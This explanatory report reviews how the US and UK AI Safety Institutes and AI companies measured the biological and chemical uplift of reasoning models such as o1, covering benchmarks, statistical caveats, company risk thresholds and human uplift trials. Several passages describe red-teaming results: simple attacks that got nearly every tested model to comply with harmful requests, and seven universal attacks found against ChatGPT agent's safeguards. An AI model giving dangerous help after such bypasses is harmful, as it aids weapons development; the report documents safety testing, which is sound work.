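# How the US and UK AI Safety Institutes Assessed the Biological and Chemical Risks of Reasoning Models

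## The two institutes, the idea of uplift, and testing before o1

Two government bodies, one British and one American, test leading AI models for abilities that could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. They began with ordinary language models, which learn from large amounts of text and write text in reply. Since late 2024 they have also tested reasoning models, which are language models trained to work through a problem in many steps before answering. OpenAI's o1 was an early example, and the two bodies published their joint test of it in December 2024 as *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*. Much of their other testing remains unpublished, so it is important to understand what the published numbers measure.

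### The two institutes

The British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced the UK AI Safety Institute (UK AISI; below, the UK institute) on 26 October 2023, and the government launched it a week later at a summit at Bletchley Park. Donelan's *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update* (2023), a letter from the technology secretary to a House of Lords committee, described it as a more permanent form of an existing taskforce, with a mission to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity". Ministers had in mind the surprise of ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot. The foreword to *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the founding paper from the science ministry (DSIT), calls ChatGPT's release "a Sputnik moment for humanity". The institute changed its name to the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025, according to a note on UK AISI's *Fourth progress report*.

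The US AI Safety Institute (US AISI; below, the US centre) came out of President Biden's executive order on AI and started work in February 2024, according to Nextgov's *OpenAI, Anthropic to collab with NIST on AI safety testing* (2024). It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency. It became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025 and the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in 2026. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that it had stopped publishing its research by then.

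Companies gave both institutes access voluntarily. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) records a statement on safety testing that company leaders joined a group of governments in making at Bletchley Park. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* announced that Anthropic and OpenAI had signed memoranda in August 2024 giving the US institute access to major new models before and after release. Jackson's *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (2024) noted that these agreements were not legally binding. A company that grants access voluntarily has a large say in which version of the model the testers see, for how long, and with how much of its safety training in place.

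### What uplift is

Uplift is how much more successful a person is at a task with an AI model than with other available help, such as the internet. As a harmless example, suppose some beginners have to measure the vitamin C in orange juice by titration. They drip iodine solution into the juice until its colour changes, then calculate the vitamin C from the amount of iodine used. The method is in school textbooks, but stopping at the right drop takes practice.

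Suppose a hundred beginners try it with the internet alone, and 30 come within five per cent of the true figure. Another hundred have the internet and an AI model, and 45 succeed. The uplift is 15 percentage points. It would be equally correct to say that the model made success one and a half times as likely, or that it nearly doubled the odds (from 30:70 to 45:55), so a multiple means little without the two success rates. This uplift also applies only to these people and this task. Professional chemists, who nearly always succeed anyway, would show almost no uplift from the same model.

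A model can contain a great deal of information about titration and still give a beginner no uplift. A textbook may be just as useful, or the beginner may not think to tell the model that the juice they are titrating is full of pulp.

Safeguards, such as trained refusals and monitoring, stop a model from giving harmful help but don't remove its knowledge. If a company trained its model to refuse all questions about titration, a user who found a way round the refusals would still get the answers. Testers can also mistake a refusal for ignorance. A forum post, *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, raised this worry about the UK institute's test of an Anthropic model in the summer of 2024. The post inferred from what Anthropic had left unsaid that the institute had only shallow access, and suggested that users with more time might later draw out dangerous abilities that the testers had missed. The claim about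 access is a guess, but refusals can hide abilities in any test that leaves them switched on.

The likelihood of an attack depends on motives, money, materials and policing, which tests of a model do not measure. In their technical report on a later version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) acknowledge that assessing the size and probability of a risk requires considering a range of other factors that their tests did not cover.

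### Kinds of evidence, from the least direct to the most

Multiple-choice benchmarks are the least direct measure of uplift. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks on which testers score models, often against an expert baseline (the score of human specialists on the same questions). A model asked which substance marks the end of the titration (starch, salt, sugar or chalk) may find the answer by eliminating the implausible options. The US AISI and UK AISI report acknowledges that this can happen with its own biology questions. It treats such tests as a preliminary indication, most useful when they expose large gaps in a model's knowledge. Testers need another method once a model matches the experts.

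Open-ended questions have no answer options to choose from. If asked why a reading came out twice as high as it should, the model has to find the fault itself. The answers are harder to grade, however, and nobody has to act on them in this kind of test either.

A written laboratory plan, or protocol, comes closer, because one missing step can ruin the whole plan. The UK institute asks models for protocols for biological procedures that have both peaceful and harmful uses. According to UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, an AI judge scores each plan from 1 to 10, and a score below five means that the plan lacks at least one essential component. To check the scores, the institute had some of the plans tried in a wet lab, where people handle real biological or chemical materials. These trials are good evidence that a plan can work, but they don't show whether a beginner could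 carry it out. The same report notes that non-experts generally find protocols hard to follow.

Human uplift studies compare people who have an AI model with people who do not, usually assigning them to groups at random. In a study done on paper or at a computer, the beginners would answer questions about the titration or write a plan for it without handling the iodine. Scale Labs, the research arm of a data company, ran a study of this kind with the biosecurity group SecureBio and two universities, using computer-based biology tasks. Non-experts with AI consistently outperformed a group limited to internet search, and on several benchmarks they outperformed trained experts.

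Only a wet-lab study shows whether the beginner stops at the right drop. It is the most direct evidence of the five, and the US centre called it a better guide to real-world impact than its own multiple-choice tests. It is also difficult to do well. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 16 practitioners who had run human uplift studies in biology and other fields. A company may update its model partway through a study, so that participants in the same group no longer use the same version. So many people now use AI every day that it is hard to assemble a clean "internet only" group. The studies discussed in the interviews had between fewer than 20 and nearly 5,000 participants, with a median of 110. In three of the 16 cases, the researchers expected never to publish, for proprietary or security reasons. Uplift studies in this field normally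 use a harmless stand-in for the dangerous task, so someone still has to judge how far the results apply to the dangerous one.

### Company thresholds

The companies make their own assessments. A company threshold is a capability level, defined by an AI company, at which it promises stronger safeguards. In December 2024 OpenAI was working from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), which has four levels of risk for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats:

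| Level | What the model does |
|---|---|
| Low | Gives information about as useful as that in textbooks and search engines |
| Medium | Gives existing experts meaningfully better help towards creating a known threat |
| High | Enables an expert to develop a novel threat, or gives meaningfully better help that enables anyone with basic training in a relevant field to create a threat |
| Critical | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or enables anyone at all to create a known one, or completes the whole process through connected equipment without human intervention |

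The framework's example of "basic training" is an introductory undergraduate biology course. In the orange juice example, a Medium model helps the working chemist, while a High model gets the first-year student to the right answer or helps the chemist invent a new method. OpenAI tolerated Medium on the grounds that experts already have the knowledge, and a reputation to lose, so the added risk is limited. Help for people with basic training would be "a major increase in accessibility". The line between Medium and High mattered because OpenAI could release a model only if it rated Medium or below with its safeguards in place. The framework called its thresholds speculative, and OpenAI replaced the definitions in April 2025 with its *Preparedness Framework v2*.

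These definitions of uplift specify who receives the help and compare it with what that person could get elsewhere. A government test score usually does neither. If a model answers 80 per cent of a set of titration questions correctly and chemists answer 70 per cent, a student using the model may still fail in the lab, and a chemist may gain nothing from it. OpenAI's framework does not quantify uplift or give a score at which a model moves from Medium to High.

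OpenAI does not convert its own scores mechanically into risk ratings either. The system card for o1, the safety document that accompanies the model, describes a two-stage procedure (OpenAI, 2024). Staff first match test results to possible risk levels, which they call indicators. An internal Safety Advisory Group then reviews these and settles the rating, looking further into the data whenever a result reaches or nears an indicator's threshold. A government score could therefore be at most one more piece of evidence for that group to weigh. A high score would not settle whether a model should be rated High, though a very poor one would count against that rating, since a model that gets the chemistry wrong is unlikely to guide a student through it successfully.

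### What the institutes had published before o1

The UK institute published its first chemistry and biology results on 20 May 2024, in *Advanced AI evaluations at AISI* (2024). It tested five publicly available models and replaced their names with colours. The models answered more than 600 unpublished, open-ended questions on basic biology, advanced biology, advanced chemistry and automating laboratory work. The human experts had PhDs or relevant work experience, could search the web, and had up to an hour for each question.

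Most of the models did about as well as the experts. The Yellow model gave incomplete answers more often than the experts did, and the Green model was slightly weaker. The Purple model did better than the experts on questions that called for new research ideas in advanced biology. Models sometimes used functions that do not exist when asked to write code for laboratory robots.

The comparison involved few experts, with two answering each basic biology question and three answering each question in chemistry and automation. An AI graded the answers. It almost never passed an answer that human graders had failed, but it agreed with them less than they agreed with one another (0.52 against 0.8 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement), mainly because of differences over what counted as partly correct. Still, the result is strong evidence of knowledge. It is also some evidence of uplift.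 If a model alone can match an expert who has an hour and a search engine, a beginner who knows what to ask can get expert answers from the model in moments. The institute did not claim more than this. It wrote that it was running randomised trials of human uplift, but gave no results from them.

The institute tested safeguards separately, on four of the five models. It recorded whether each model complied with harmful requests, and whether it still answered harmless questions on similar subjects correctly after an attack on its refusals. Under simple attacks, every model complied with almost every harmful question at least once in five attempts, and the answers to the harmless questions did not get substantially worse. Refusals in the models of early 2024 therefore did little to stop a determined user from getting at what the model knew. The institute still declined to call any model "safe"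 or "unsafe".

Six months later, the two institutes published their first results together, on the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, as MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024) noted. This was a pre-deployment test, meaning that Anthropic gave the institutes access to the model before its public release, on 22 October 2024. The biology findings came only from the US institute. The summary, US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, states that the UK institute was not publishing its own biology findings "at this time".

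The US centre used LAB-Bench, a public set of multiple-choice questions about practical biological research, and ran five of its eight parts, 1,166 questions in all. For two of the parts it let the model write and run code with standard biology software, because the human experts had also had tools. The results, as the US AISI and UK AISI report gives them, were mixed:

| Part of LAB-Bench | Questions | Claude 3.5 Sonnet against human experts |
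|---|---|---|
| DNA and protein sequences (with tools) | 600 | Slightly better |
| Tables in research papers | 244 | Similar |
| Figures in research papers | 181 | Significantly weaker |
| Laboratory protocols | 108 | Significantly weaker |
| Cloning workflows (with tools) | 33 | Significantly weaker |

The tools clearly helped with the sequence questions but had no clear effect on cloning. Since real users have tools too, testers had to measure their effect. Chance affects scores more on the smaller question sets. The report calculates the standard error by dividing the standard deviation of the scores by the square root of the number of questions. For a model that gets about half the questions right, the standard error is roughly nine percentage points on the 33 cloning questions and two on the 600 sequence questions.

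The models that the US centre ran for comparison included o1-preview, the version of o1 that OpenAI had released in September, so these charts already covered a reasoning model. According to the summary, the new Claude performed comparably to the other models.

The joint test did not cover chemistry, and its published biology part did not cover knowledge of weapons. The US centre wrote that it had looked only at practical research tasks and had left "unequivocally risky activities" to further evaluations. Both bodies found that they could get round the model's built-in safeguards in most cases or routinely, but this result concerned refusals in general rather than biology in particular.

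In May, the UK institute published scores for models already in public use, without naming them. In November, it withheld its biology findings on a named model that had been on sale for four weeks, and gave no reason. Outsiders can't tell whether the findings were worrying, unremarkable, or impossible to describe without revealing the test questions.

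## The joint test of o1 in December 2024 and OpenAI's own rating

OpenAI released o1 on 5 December 2024, along with a system card that rated the model Medium for chemical and biological risk. The two institutes had already tested o1 and given OpenAI their initial findings, but they did not publish their report, which contains no risk rating, until 18 December.

### How the institutes tested o1

Each institute ran its own tests during a limited period before o1's release. The tests covered biology, cyber attacks, and software and AI development. In their announcement, US AISI and UK AISI say that specialists from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped the US institute with biology.

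Staff first tried o1 on a practice set of tasks and checked the results for faults that might make it look less capable than it was. They adjusted their prompts and software, ran the full tests, fixed some of the remaining problems and ran the full tests again. US AISI and UK AISI acknowledge in their technical report that users with more time would probably find further ways to improve the model's performance.

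OpenAI had given the testers an early version of o1, which had trouble calling tools (sending commands to other software) and formatting its output. The testers rewrote prompts and added simple ways for the model to recover from errors, but warned that a version better suited to using tools might score higher. The early version also lacked some of the safeguards OpenAI planned for the public one. Refusals therefore probably interfered less with measuring the model's ability, but the scores don't show how the released model would have responded to a malicious user.

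The institutes compared o1 with four other models: o1-preview, OpenAI's GPT-4o, and the June and October versions of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. All except the October Claude had been available for months. If o1 was no better than these, its release would probably add little to what a malicious user could already do, though the existing models might themselves be dangerous. The comparison was rough because the testers mostly gave every model the same number of attempts, whatever each attempt cost, and their software may have suited some models better than others.

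### What the published report left out

All the published biology findings come from the US institute. The UK institute withheld its own, as it had with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and again gave no reason. TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) reported that the UK institute often withholds its results, citing security and intellectual property.

According to TIME, the British institute's testers asked o1 about harmless viruses instead of dangerous ones, because they had agreed not to enter classified information into the companies' models. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, argued that a model able to give detailed advice about a harmless virus could do the same for a dangerous one.

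These unpublished tests probably came closer to the real concern than the published American tests, which covered general laboratory research. UK AISI later reported that AI models first wrote feasible protocols in its tests in late 2024. That fits the timing of o1 but doesn't identify o1 as the model involved.

Chemistry was not one of the three areas in the joint report. Neither institute reported a human uplift study, so the report has no direct evidence about how much o1 would help a person with laboratory work.

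### LAB-Bench

For its biology test, the US centre again used five question sets from LAB-Bench, which the research organisation FutureHouse had published earlier that year. It preferred these practical questions because the best models already matched experts on many benchmarks of textbook knowledge. The human scores came from PhD-level biologists. o1 compared with them as follows:

| Question set | Questions | Task | o1 against human experts, single attempts |
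|---|---|---|---|
| SeqQA (with tools) | 600 | Interpret and manipulate DNA and protein sequences | Weaker, but close |
| CloningScenarios (with tools) | 33 | Work through multi-step procedures for joining and copying DNA | Weaker |
| ProtocolQA | 108 | Find faults in laboratory protocols and suggest changes | Weaker |
| FigQA | 181 | Interpret figures in research papers | Weaker |
| TableQA | 244 | Interpret tables in research papers | Similar |

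The centre considered SeqQA, CloningScenarios and ProtocolQA particularly relevant to biological risk because they cover core laboratory work. The only set on which o1 matched the experts, TableQA, was not one of these three.

*LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026) introduced a successor to the benchmark and described the compromises in the original. The original's designers used multiple-choice questions to make grading easier. They also pasted DNA sequences directly into the questions to suit the models of the time and showed figures without the papers they came from, whereas a working biologist has to find the right paper or data file first. Recent models' accuracy was 26 to 46 percentage points lower on the more realistic questions. The new questions are also harder in other ways, but the size of the drop suggests that a good score on the original overstated how useful a model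 would be in practice.

The scoring of skipped questions also affected the comparison with experts. The experts had been allowed to skip questions, but the centre made the models answer every one, so it gave the experts the marks they would have earned on average by guessing on those they skipped. An expert who answered 70 out of 100 four-option questions correctly and skipped 20 would receive another five marks, for a score of 75 per cent. The centre also ran a version of the test without tools in which models could skip questions. In that version, o1 and the other models skipped more often than the experts and were still less accurate on the questions they answered.

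### Tools and answer options

As in the Claude test, the centre gave the models standard biology software packages for the sequence and cloning questions. The packages greatly improved o1's score on SeqQA, bringing it close to the experts' score. They made only a marginal difference in single attempts on CloningScenarios.

A month earlier, the centre had found the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet slightly better than the experts on SeqQA with tools. Surprisingly, o1 did not do as well, despite being a reasoning model. Its trouble with calling tools may partly explain this, since SeqQA and CloningScenarios were the only sets for which the models had tools. These tools were also fairly basic, and the centre thought that web search or software designed for these tasks could have raised the scores.

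The centre removed the answer options from five types of SeqQA question, 40 of each, to find out how much the options helped. Scores for o1 and most of the other models generally fell. On one type the options had made little difference, apparently because the model either found the right places in the sequence or did not. Many of o1's wrong answers were very close, such as a length of 380 where the correct answer was 379. A model that is out by one can get full marks by picking the nearest option, so the multiple-choice scores included some answers that o1 could not have produced exactly by itself.

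### The commonest of 20 answers

A language model's output is partly random, so its answers to the same question can vary. The centre asked o1 each cloning question 20 times and counted only the most common answer. By this measure, o1 with tools matched the human experts.

This method reduces random errors. Suppose a question has two plausible options and o1 chooses the right one 60 per cent of the time. The most common of 20 answers will then be right about 81 per cent of the time, with ties settled by a coin toss. If o1 chooses the right option only 40 per cent of the time, the most common answer will be right only about 19 per cent of the time, because repetition also reinforces a misunderstanding. The improvement on CloningScenarios therefore suggests that o1 was losing marks by answering inconsistently on questions where it chose the right answer more often than any other.

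A real user could also ask a question 20 times for much less than the cost of hiring an expert. But counting the answers is much harder with 20 written plans that all differ slightly than with choices of A, B, C or D.

The result also depends on 33 questions, so the standard error is as large as it was in the Claude test. If o1 answered half of them correctly, its score on a very large set of similar questions could plausibly be anywhere from 33 to 67 per cent, using the usual 95 per cent margin of error. The error bars in the centre's charts are about half as wide as that range, and the true figure would fall outside them about one time in three.

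Even the wider margin may be too narrow. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue that standard error bars usually greatly understate the uncertainty of small, specialised benchmarks, and recommend other methods for sets of fewer than a few hundred questions. The experts' score also has a margin of error, and "matched" means only that the test could not detect a difference between their score and o1's. Later models have scored above the human level on CloningScenarios, although Laurent and colleagues again caution about the reliability of the human scores.

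### What the testers concluded

On the biology questions, US AISI found o1 generally comparable to the best of the other models. Across all three areas, US AISI and UK AISI reported a clear advance only in cybersecurity challenges involving cryptography. They called the findings preliminary and cautioned against taking them as a sign that o1 was safe or fit for release.

The centre also wrote that it remained "uncertain" how o1's biological abilities would translate into real-world risk, and that it wanted better question sets and wet-lab uplift studies to find out more. This was reasonable, because the model had answered multiple-choice questions and the test involved no lab work.

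### OpenAI's tests and its Medium rating

OpenAI asked more directly about weapons. Its tests covered the stages of creating a biological threat, and for some of them it used "pre-mitigation" versions of o1, which had not had the additional safety training given to the public model. The main results with human or model comparisons were:

| OpenAI's test | o1's result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Long written answers, judged by 46 biology experts | Won 75% of comparisons on accuracy, 69% on clarity and 80% on ease of execution | Answers by leading experts with internet access |
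| Virology troubleshooting, 350 multiple-choice questions | 59% | GPT-4o scored 18 points lower |
| ProtocolQA without answer options, 108 questions | 8 points above GPT-4o | Below the median expert (42%) |
| BioLP-Bench, short answers about faulty protocols | 33–34% | Average expert 38.4% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting, multiple choice | Between 57% and 80% | Median expert 57%, expert consensus 80% |

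Tacit knowledge is what people learn from experience or colleagues and seldom write down. For the virology and tacit-knowledge questions in the table, OpenAI scored the most common of 32 answers, so these results have the same advantage over single attempts as the US centre's cloning result. On another 50 open-ended questions about tacit knowledge, o1 beat GPT-4o by at least 11 points but was only slightly better than o1-preview.

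o1 did badly at carrying out tasks by itself. OpenAI gave it three computer tasks of the kind that a laboratory assistant might do. In the basic set-up it scored 83 per cent on one, which involved looking up a record in a public database, and failed the other two every time. OpenAI concluded that models could not yet automate this work.

Six biology experts also spent a week answering questions about biological threats with o1's help. All six found it significantly more useful than the internet alone, mainly because it sped up their searches, and two said it gave them information they would not have found online. It sometimes gave them incorrect details. This exercise is the closest OpenAI came to measuring uplift from o1, but it relied on the impressions of only six people.

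For the hardest part of the assessment, OpenAI brought in biosecurity and chemistry experts from Signature Science, a company that specialises in national security and the life sciences. They devised 34 scenarios to test whether a pre-mitigation version of o1 could help design new chemical or biological weapons. They rated 22 of the scenarios Medium, 12 Low and none High or Critical. The model was good at combining published research, but the experts found that it gave no significant uplift over existing resources in designing new threats that would work.

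These scenarios were also the main evidence on chemistry. OpenAI had run some general chemistry question sets but left the results out of the card. Its "chemical and biological" rating was therefore based mostly on evidence about biology, and the joint report could not supply the missing evidence on chemistry.

OpenAI rated o1 Medium because the model could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. It thought this ability might be an early sign of stronger ones. As a precaution, it gave the same rating with and without safeguards. OpenAI had also rated o1-preview Medium, the highest rating at which its rules allowed a release.

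OpenAI ran its risk tests on a near-final version of o1 and judged that the results still applied to the released version, because the later changes were small improvements in following instructions and formats. The blogger thezvi, in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, objected that this defeated the purpose of testing before release, and quoted an OpenAI employee who said the released model was better. The system card also had no separate results for o1 pro, a more capable version. The blogger pointed out that a decision to release a model needs an upper bound on what the model can do, whereas OpenAI described its tests as giving a lower bound.

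The objection is a good reason to distrust the exact scores, and it also applies to the joint test, because the institutes had an early version too. It is a weaker argument against the rating. thezvi suspected that o1 deserved a higher rating in some other areas, but would have been surprised if it were High in any of them.

### Whether the two assessments conflict

The US centre compared o1 with experts and other models on ordinary research tasks. OpenAI wanted to know whether o1 would help someone make a weapon, and which people it would help. It mentioned the government tests in its system card but did not include their results or say whether they had affected its rating.

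Both assessments tested o1 on ProtocolQA, and it did worse than human experts each time. The centre kept the answer options and compared o1 with the benchmark's original experts. OpenAI removed the options and recruited 19 new experts for comparison, all PhD scientists with more than a year of laboratory experience. The agreement between these tests makes o1's weakness at troubleshooting common protocols one of the best-supported findings in either document.

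o1 fell short of the experts on four of the centre's five question sets, yet OpenAI's judges found its written answers more accurate than those of leading experts three times out of four. The tasks behind these seemingly contradictory results were very different. The judges were comparing explanations, and o1 was good at gathering and explaining published knowledge. LAB-Bench questions have exact answers, which a model can get wrong even when it explains the subject well. The judges also assessed "ease of execution" by reading the procedures, which nobody tried.

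The overall verdicts are compatible. The centre found o1 about as capable as the best existing models, and OpenAI gave it the same rating as its predecessor. But the centre's results do not confirm that OpenAI's Medium rating was correct. A model slightly weaker than a biologist with a PhD could still greatly help a first-year student, which is the kind of help OpenAI's definition of High describes.

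OpenAI and the US centre differed most in how confident they were about the risk from beginners. OpenAI stated that its models did not enable non-experts to create biological threats, because the work requires hands-on laboratory skills that a model cannot replace. This argument is plausible, but all the participants in the biology tests that OpenAI described were experts, so those tests did not measure how much the models help beginners. A model might also help a beginner acquire the skills, for example by explaining why an attempt had failed, and o1 was better at troubleshooting than GPT-4o. The US centre left the question open pending laboratory studies.

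## 2025: higher company ratings and the UK institute's published results

When OpenAI rated o1 Medium, it said that its models did not enable non-experts to create biological threats. By July 2025, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic would rule out that its most capable new system could help non-experts do this.

### Two precautionary decisions

Anthropic moved first, releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of protections it had not applied to any earlier model. Its policy requires these protections once a model can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to make or obtain and then use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), they are meant to make the model harder to use for catastrophic harm and to stop anyone from stealing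 its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. To limit misuse, separate software monitors users' requests and the model's answers, and blocks a narrow class of dangerous information.

In its *System Card* (2025), Anthropic called applying ASL-3 to Opus 4 a "precautionary, provisional" step, which it took because it could not clearly rule out the danger. It had not established that the model had crossed the threshold, but it explained that its policy requires the stronger protections unless it has determined that a model is far enough below the threshold. Opus 4 had done better than its predecessor on tasks about acquiring viruses, and several outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tried. The smaller Claude Sonnet 4 stayed at the ordinary level.

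OpenAI followed on 17 July with ChatGPT agent, a system that can search the web, operate a browser and run code for its user. It was the first product that OpenAI had rated High for biological risk, as Fortune (2025) reported. Under the framework OpenAI had adopted in April, High meant that a model could meaningfully help a novice to create a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI wrote in its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) that it had no "definitive evidence" that the agent could do this. It reasoned that its earlier models had already been close to the threshold and that a series of small improvements could take a model across it. This argument is sensible because comparing a model mainly with other recent models, as the joint test of o1 did, can make each new model look unremarkable while the whole series becomes dangerous.

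OpenAI's own results were mixed. ChatGPT agent did no better than earlier models on virology troubleshooting, and it scored below the median expert on the open-ended version of ProtocolQA. SecureBio found it about as good as o3, OpenAI's previous reasoning model, but better on tasks that required finding and combining many sources. It correctly answered four of ten difficult questions of this kind, while o3 averaged 1.5.

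The company also tried to measure uplift in novices. Contractors with backgrounds in sciences other than biology took one-hour written quizzes about two known threats, with and without ChatGPT agent. On one subject the average score was 45 per cent without it and 51 per cent with it, and on the other it was 38 per cent without it and 37 per cent with it. The study was only large enough to detect a big effect. The participants also used an early version of the product, and OpenAI treated the exercise as a test of its safeguards, so the scores are weak evidence of how much the unprotected model could have helped.

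As with o1, the evidence was mostly about biology. OpenAI prioritized biological tests because the potential harm is greater, and also used them to rate chemical risk. In August, it gave the reasoning version of GPT-5 the same precautionary rating in nearly the same words.

### What the companies disclosed about government testing

Both institutes had early access to prototypes of ChatGPT agent, but OpenAI's account of their work concerns tests of its safeguards. The testers tried to bypass these safeguards using questions about biological risk that OpenAI had supplied. The UK institute could also see OpenAI's internal content policy and the reasoning of the models that monitored conversations, which made weaknesses easier to find. Over four rounds of testing and repair, the testers found seven universal attacks, methods that defeat the safeguards across many harmful requests. OpenAI reported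 that it had patched all seven.

This work was useful because OpenAI's case for releasing the product now depended on its safeguards. But it did not show how capable the model was, and the system card contains no government score for biology or chemistry. When Anthropic explained its decision on Opus 4, it cited third-party assessments as part of its evidence and said it expected government partners to help check its security measures. It did not name the institutes there or describe their findings.

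### The Trends Report

The UK institute published its own findings in December 2025, in the *Frontier AI Trends Report*. It had tested more than 30 models in two years and had shared the results mainly with companies and other parts of government, according to AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. The report combines these results into charts of the best score achieved by each date:

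| Test | Expert score | Progress of the best models |
|---|---|---|
| Biology, over 280 open-ended questions | 38% | Passed experts in early 2024; 60% above them in 2025 |
| Chemistry, over 280 open-ended questions | 48% | Quickly catching up with biology |
| Troubleshooting experiments | 44% in biology, 38% in chemistry | Passed experts in mid-2024; almost 90% above them in 2025 |
| Troubleshooting from images | 42%, 48% and 64% on three tasks | Passed experts in mid-2025 |
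| Writing laboratory protocols | Not given as a percentage | First feasible protocols in late 2024 |
| Designing plasmids (circular pieces of DNA) | Not given | Can find the parts, but struggle to complete a design |

The percentages in the last column are relative to the expert score. A biology score 60 per cent above the experts' 38 per cent is therefore 38 × 1.6, or about 61 per cent. The figure can't mean 60 percentage points, because the same chart puts the models of 2022 at 0.4 below the experts, and 40 points below 38 would be a negative score. By the same calculation, the best troubleshooting score was about 83 per cent. The leading model still got about four in ten of the biology questions wrong, compared with six in ten for the experts.

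The model's 23-point lead is unlikely to be due to chance, because its score on more than 280 questions has a standard error of about three points. The choice of experts matters more. Most had PhDs in relevant subjects, but UK AISI also accepted equivalent professionals, such as people with four years in biosecurity policy, who may not have done laboratory work in a long time.

The troubleshooting result is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's. The UK institute found that every leading model it tested now beat the experts, whereas ChatGPT agent fell short of the median expert on ProtocolQA five months earlier. The two tests used different kinds of questions. ProtocolQA involves finding an error planted in a published method, while the institute's questions are modeled on common problems in experimental work. On OpenAI's virology questions, even the older GPT-4o beat the average human. Whether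 a model beats experts at troubleshooting therefore depends heavily on which problems and which experts the testers choose. The institute also used AI models to grade answers, and it acknowledged that it was still working on checking such graders.

The image questions are closer to what a beginner needs. Each pairs an image, such as a dish of bacterial colonies or the reading on an instrument, with a question phrased as a novice might ask it. Until shortly before mid-2025, the models' answers were far worse than the advice of a PhD student in a relevant laboratory.

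Plasmid design was the clearest remaining weakness. Models could retrieve the DNA sequences they needed from online databases, even when the instructions did not name them, but they failed to complete the design, for example by joining the sequences in the wrong order. The institute still thought AI help might shorten the work from weeks to days, presumably with a person correcting the mistakes.

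### What 4.7 times the odds means

The report has one numerical result on human uplift. Non-experts wrote protocols for a virology procedure using either leading AI models or the internet alone. Those with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9).

If 20 per cent of people succeed with the internet alone, the odds of success are 20 to 80, or 0.25. Multiplying by 4.7 gives odds of 1.175, or about 54 successes to 46 failures. The success rate with AI is therefore about 54 per cent, which is 2.7 times the rate without it. If success were 4.7 times as likely, the rate would be 94 per cent. Some press reports confused the increase in odds with the increase in likelihood.

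The difference depends on how many people succeed without AI:

| Success without AI (illustrative) | Success with AI at 4.7 times the odds | How many times as likely |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20% | 4.0 |
| 20% | 54% | 2.7 |
| 50% | 82% | 1.6 |

UK AISI did not publish the two groups' actual success rates or the number of participants, so the size of the uplift in percentage points is unknown. It was probably substantial unless success was very rare in the internet group. Even at the bottom of the confidence interval, a 20 per cent success rate in the internet group would mean 41 per cent in the other group. But the participants only had to write a plan, not carry it out.

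### A trial in a real laboratory

The institute also made a stronger claim, writing that novices in its internal studies "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" when they have an AI model, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. It gave no figures for either statement. Without a comparison group's success rate, the novices' success does not establish any uplift, because some of them might have succeeded without AI. The link between use and success could exist even if the model were useless, because diligent people may both ask more questions and do better work, and people whose experiments are going well have more steps to ask about.

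The best public evidence on the same question comes from Active Site, a research nonprofit that ran a randomised trial in Massachusetts from June to August 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which had 153 participants with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Of these, 77 were assigned to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Each participant had up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to attempt five tasks, three of which were the core steps in making a harmless virus that cannot reproduce by itself.

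The organisers gave the novices goals but no instructions, so they had to find their own methods and pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try as often as they liked. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them. The AI group could use the leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, including o3 and Claude Opus 4, without the software filters that normally block dangerous biology. GPT-5 became available for the last two weeks.

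These are the completion rates, as Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives them:

| Task | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA into plasmids (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing the virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA (extension) | 10% | 7% |
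| All three core tasks | 5% | 7% |

Only four people with AI and five without it completed all three core tasks. The trial found no uplift on its main measure, though it was too small to rule out a moderate uplift. Hong and colleagues had expected 19 per cent of people to finish without AI and 40 per cent with it. Because so few people finished in either group, the trial had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing.

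The trial is more informative about a large effect. If AI had multiplied the odds of finishing by 4.7, as it did for writing a plan in the UK institute's study, about 19 of the 77 people in the AI group would have finished, but only four did. The bottom of the institute's interval, 2.8, would imply about 13, which is just within the trial's margin of error. The two studies used different tasks and possibly different models, but the gap suggests that most of the advantage AI gives in writing plans did not carry over to laboratory work.

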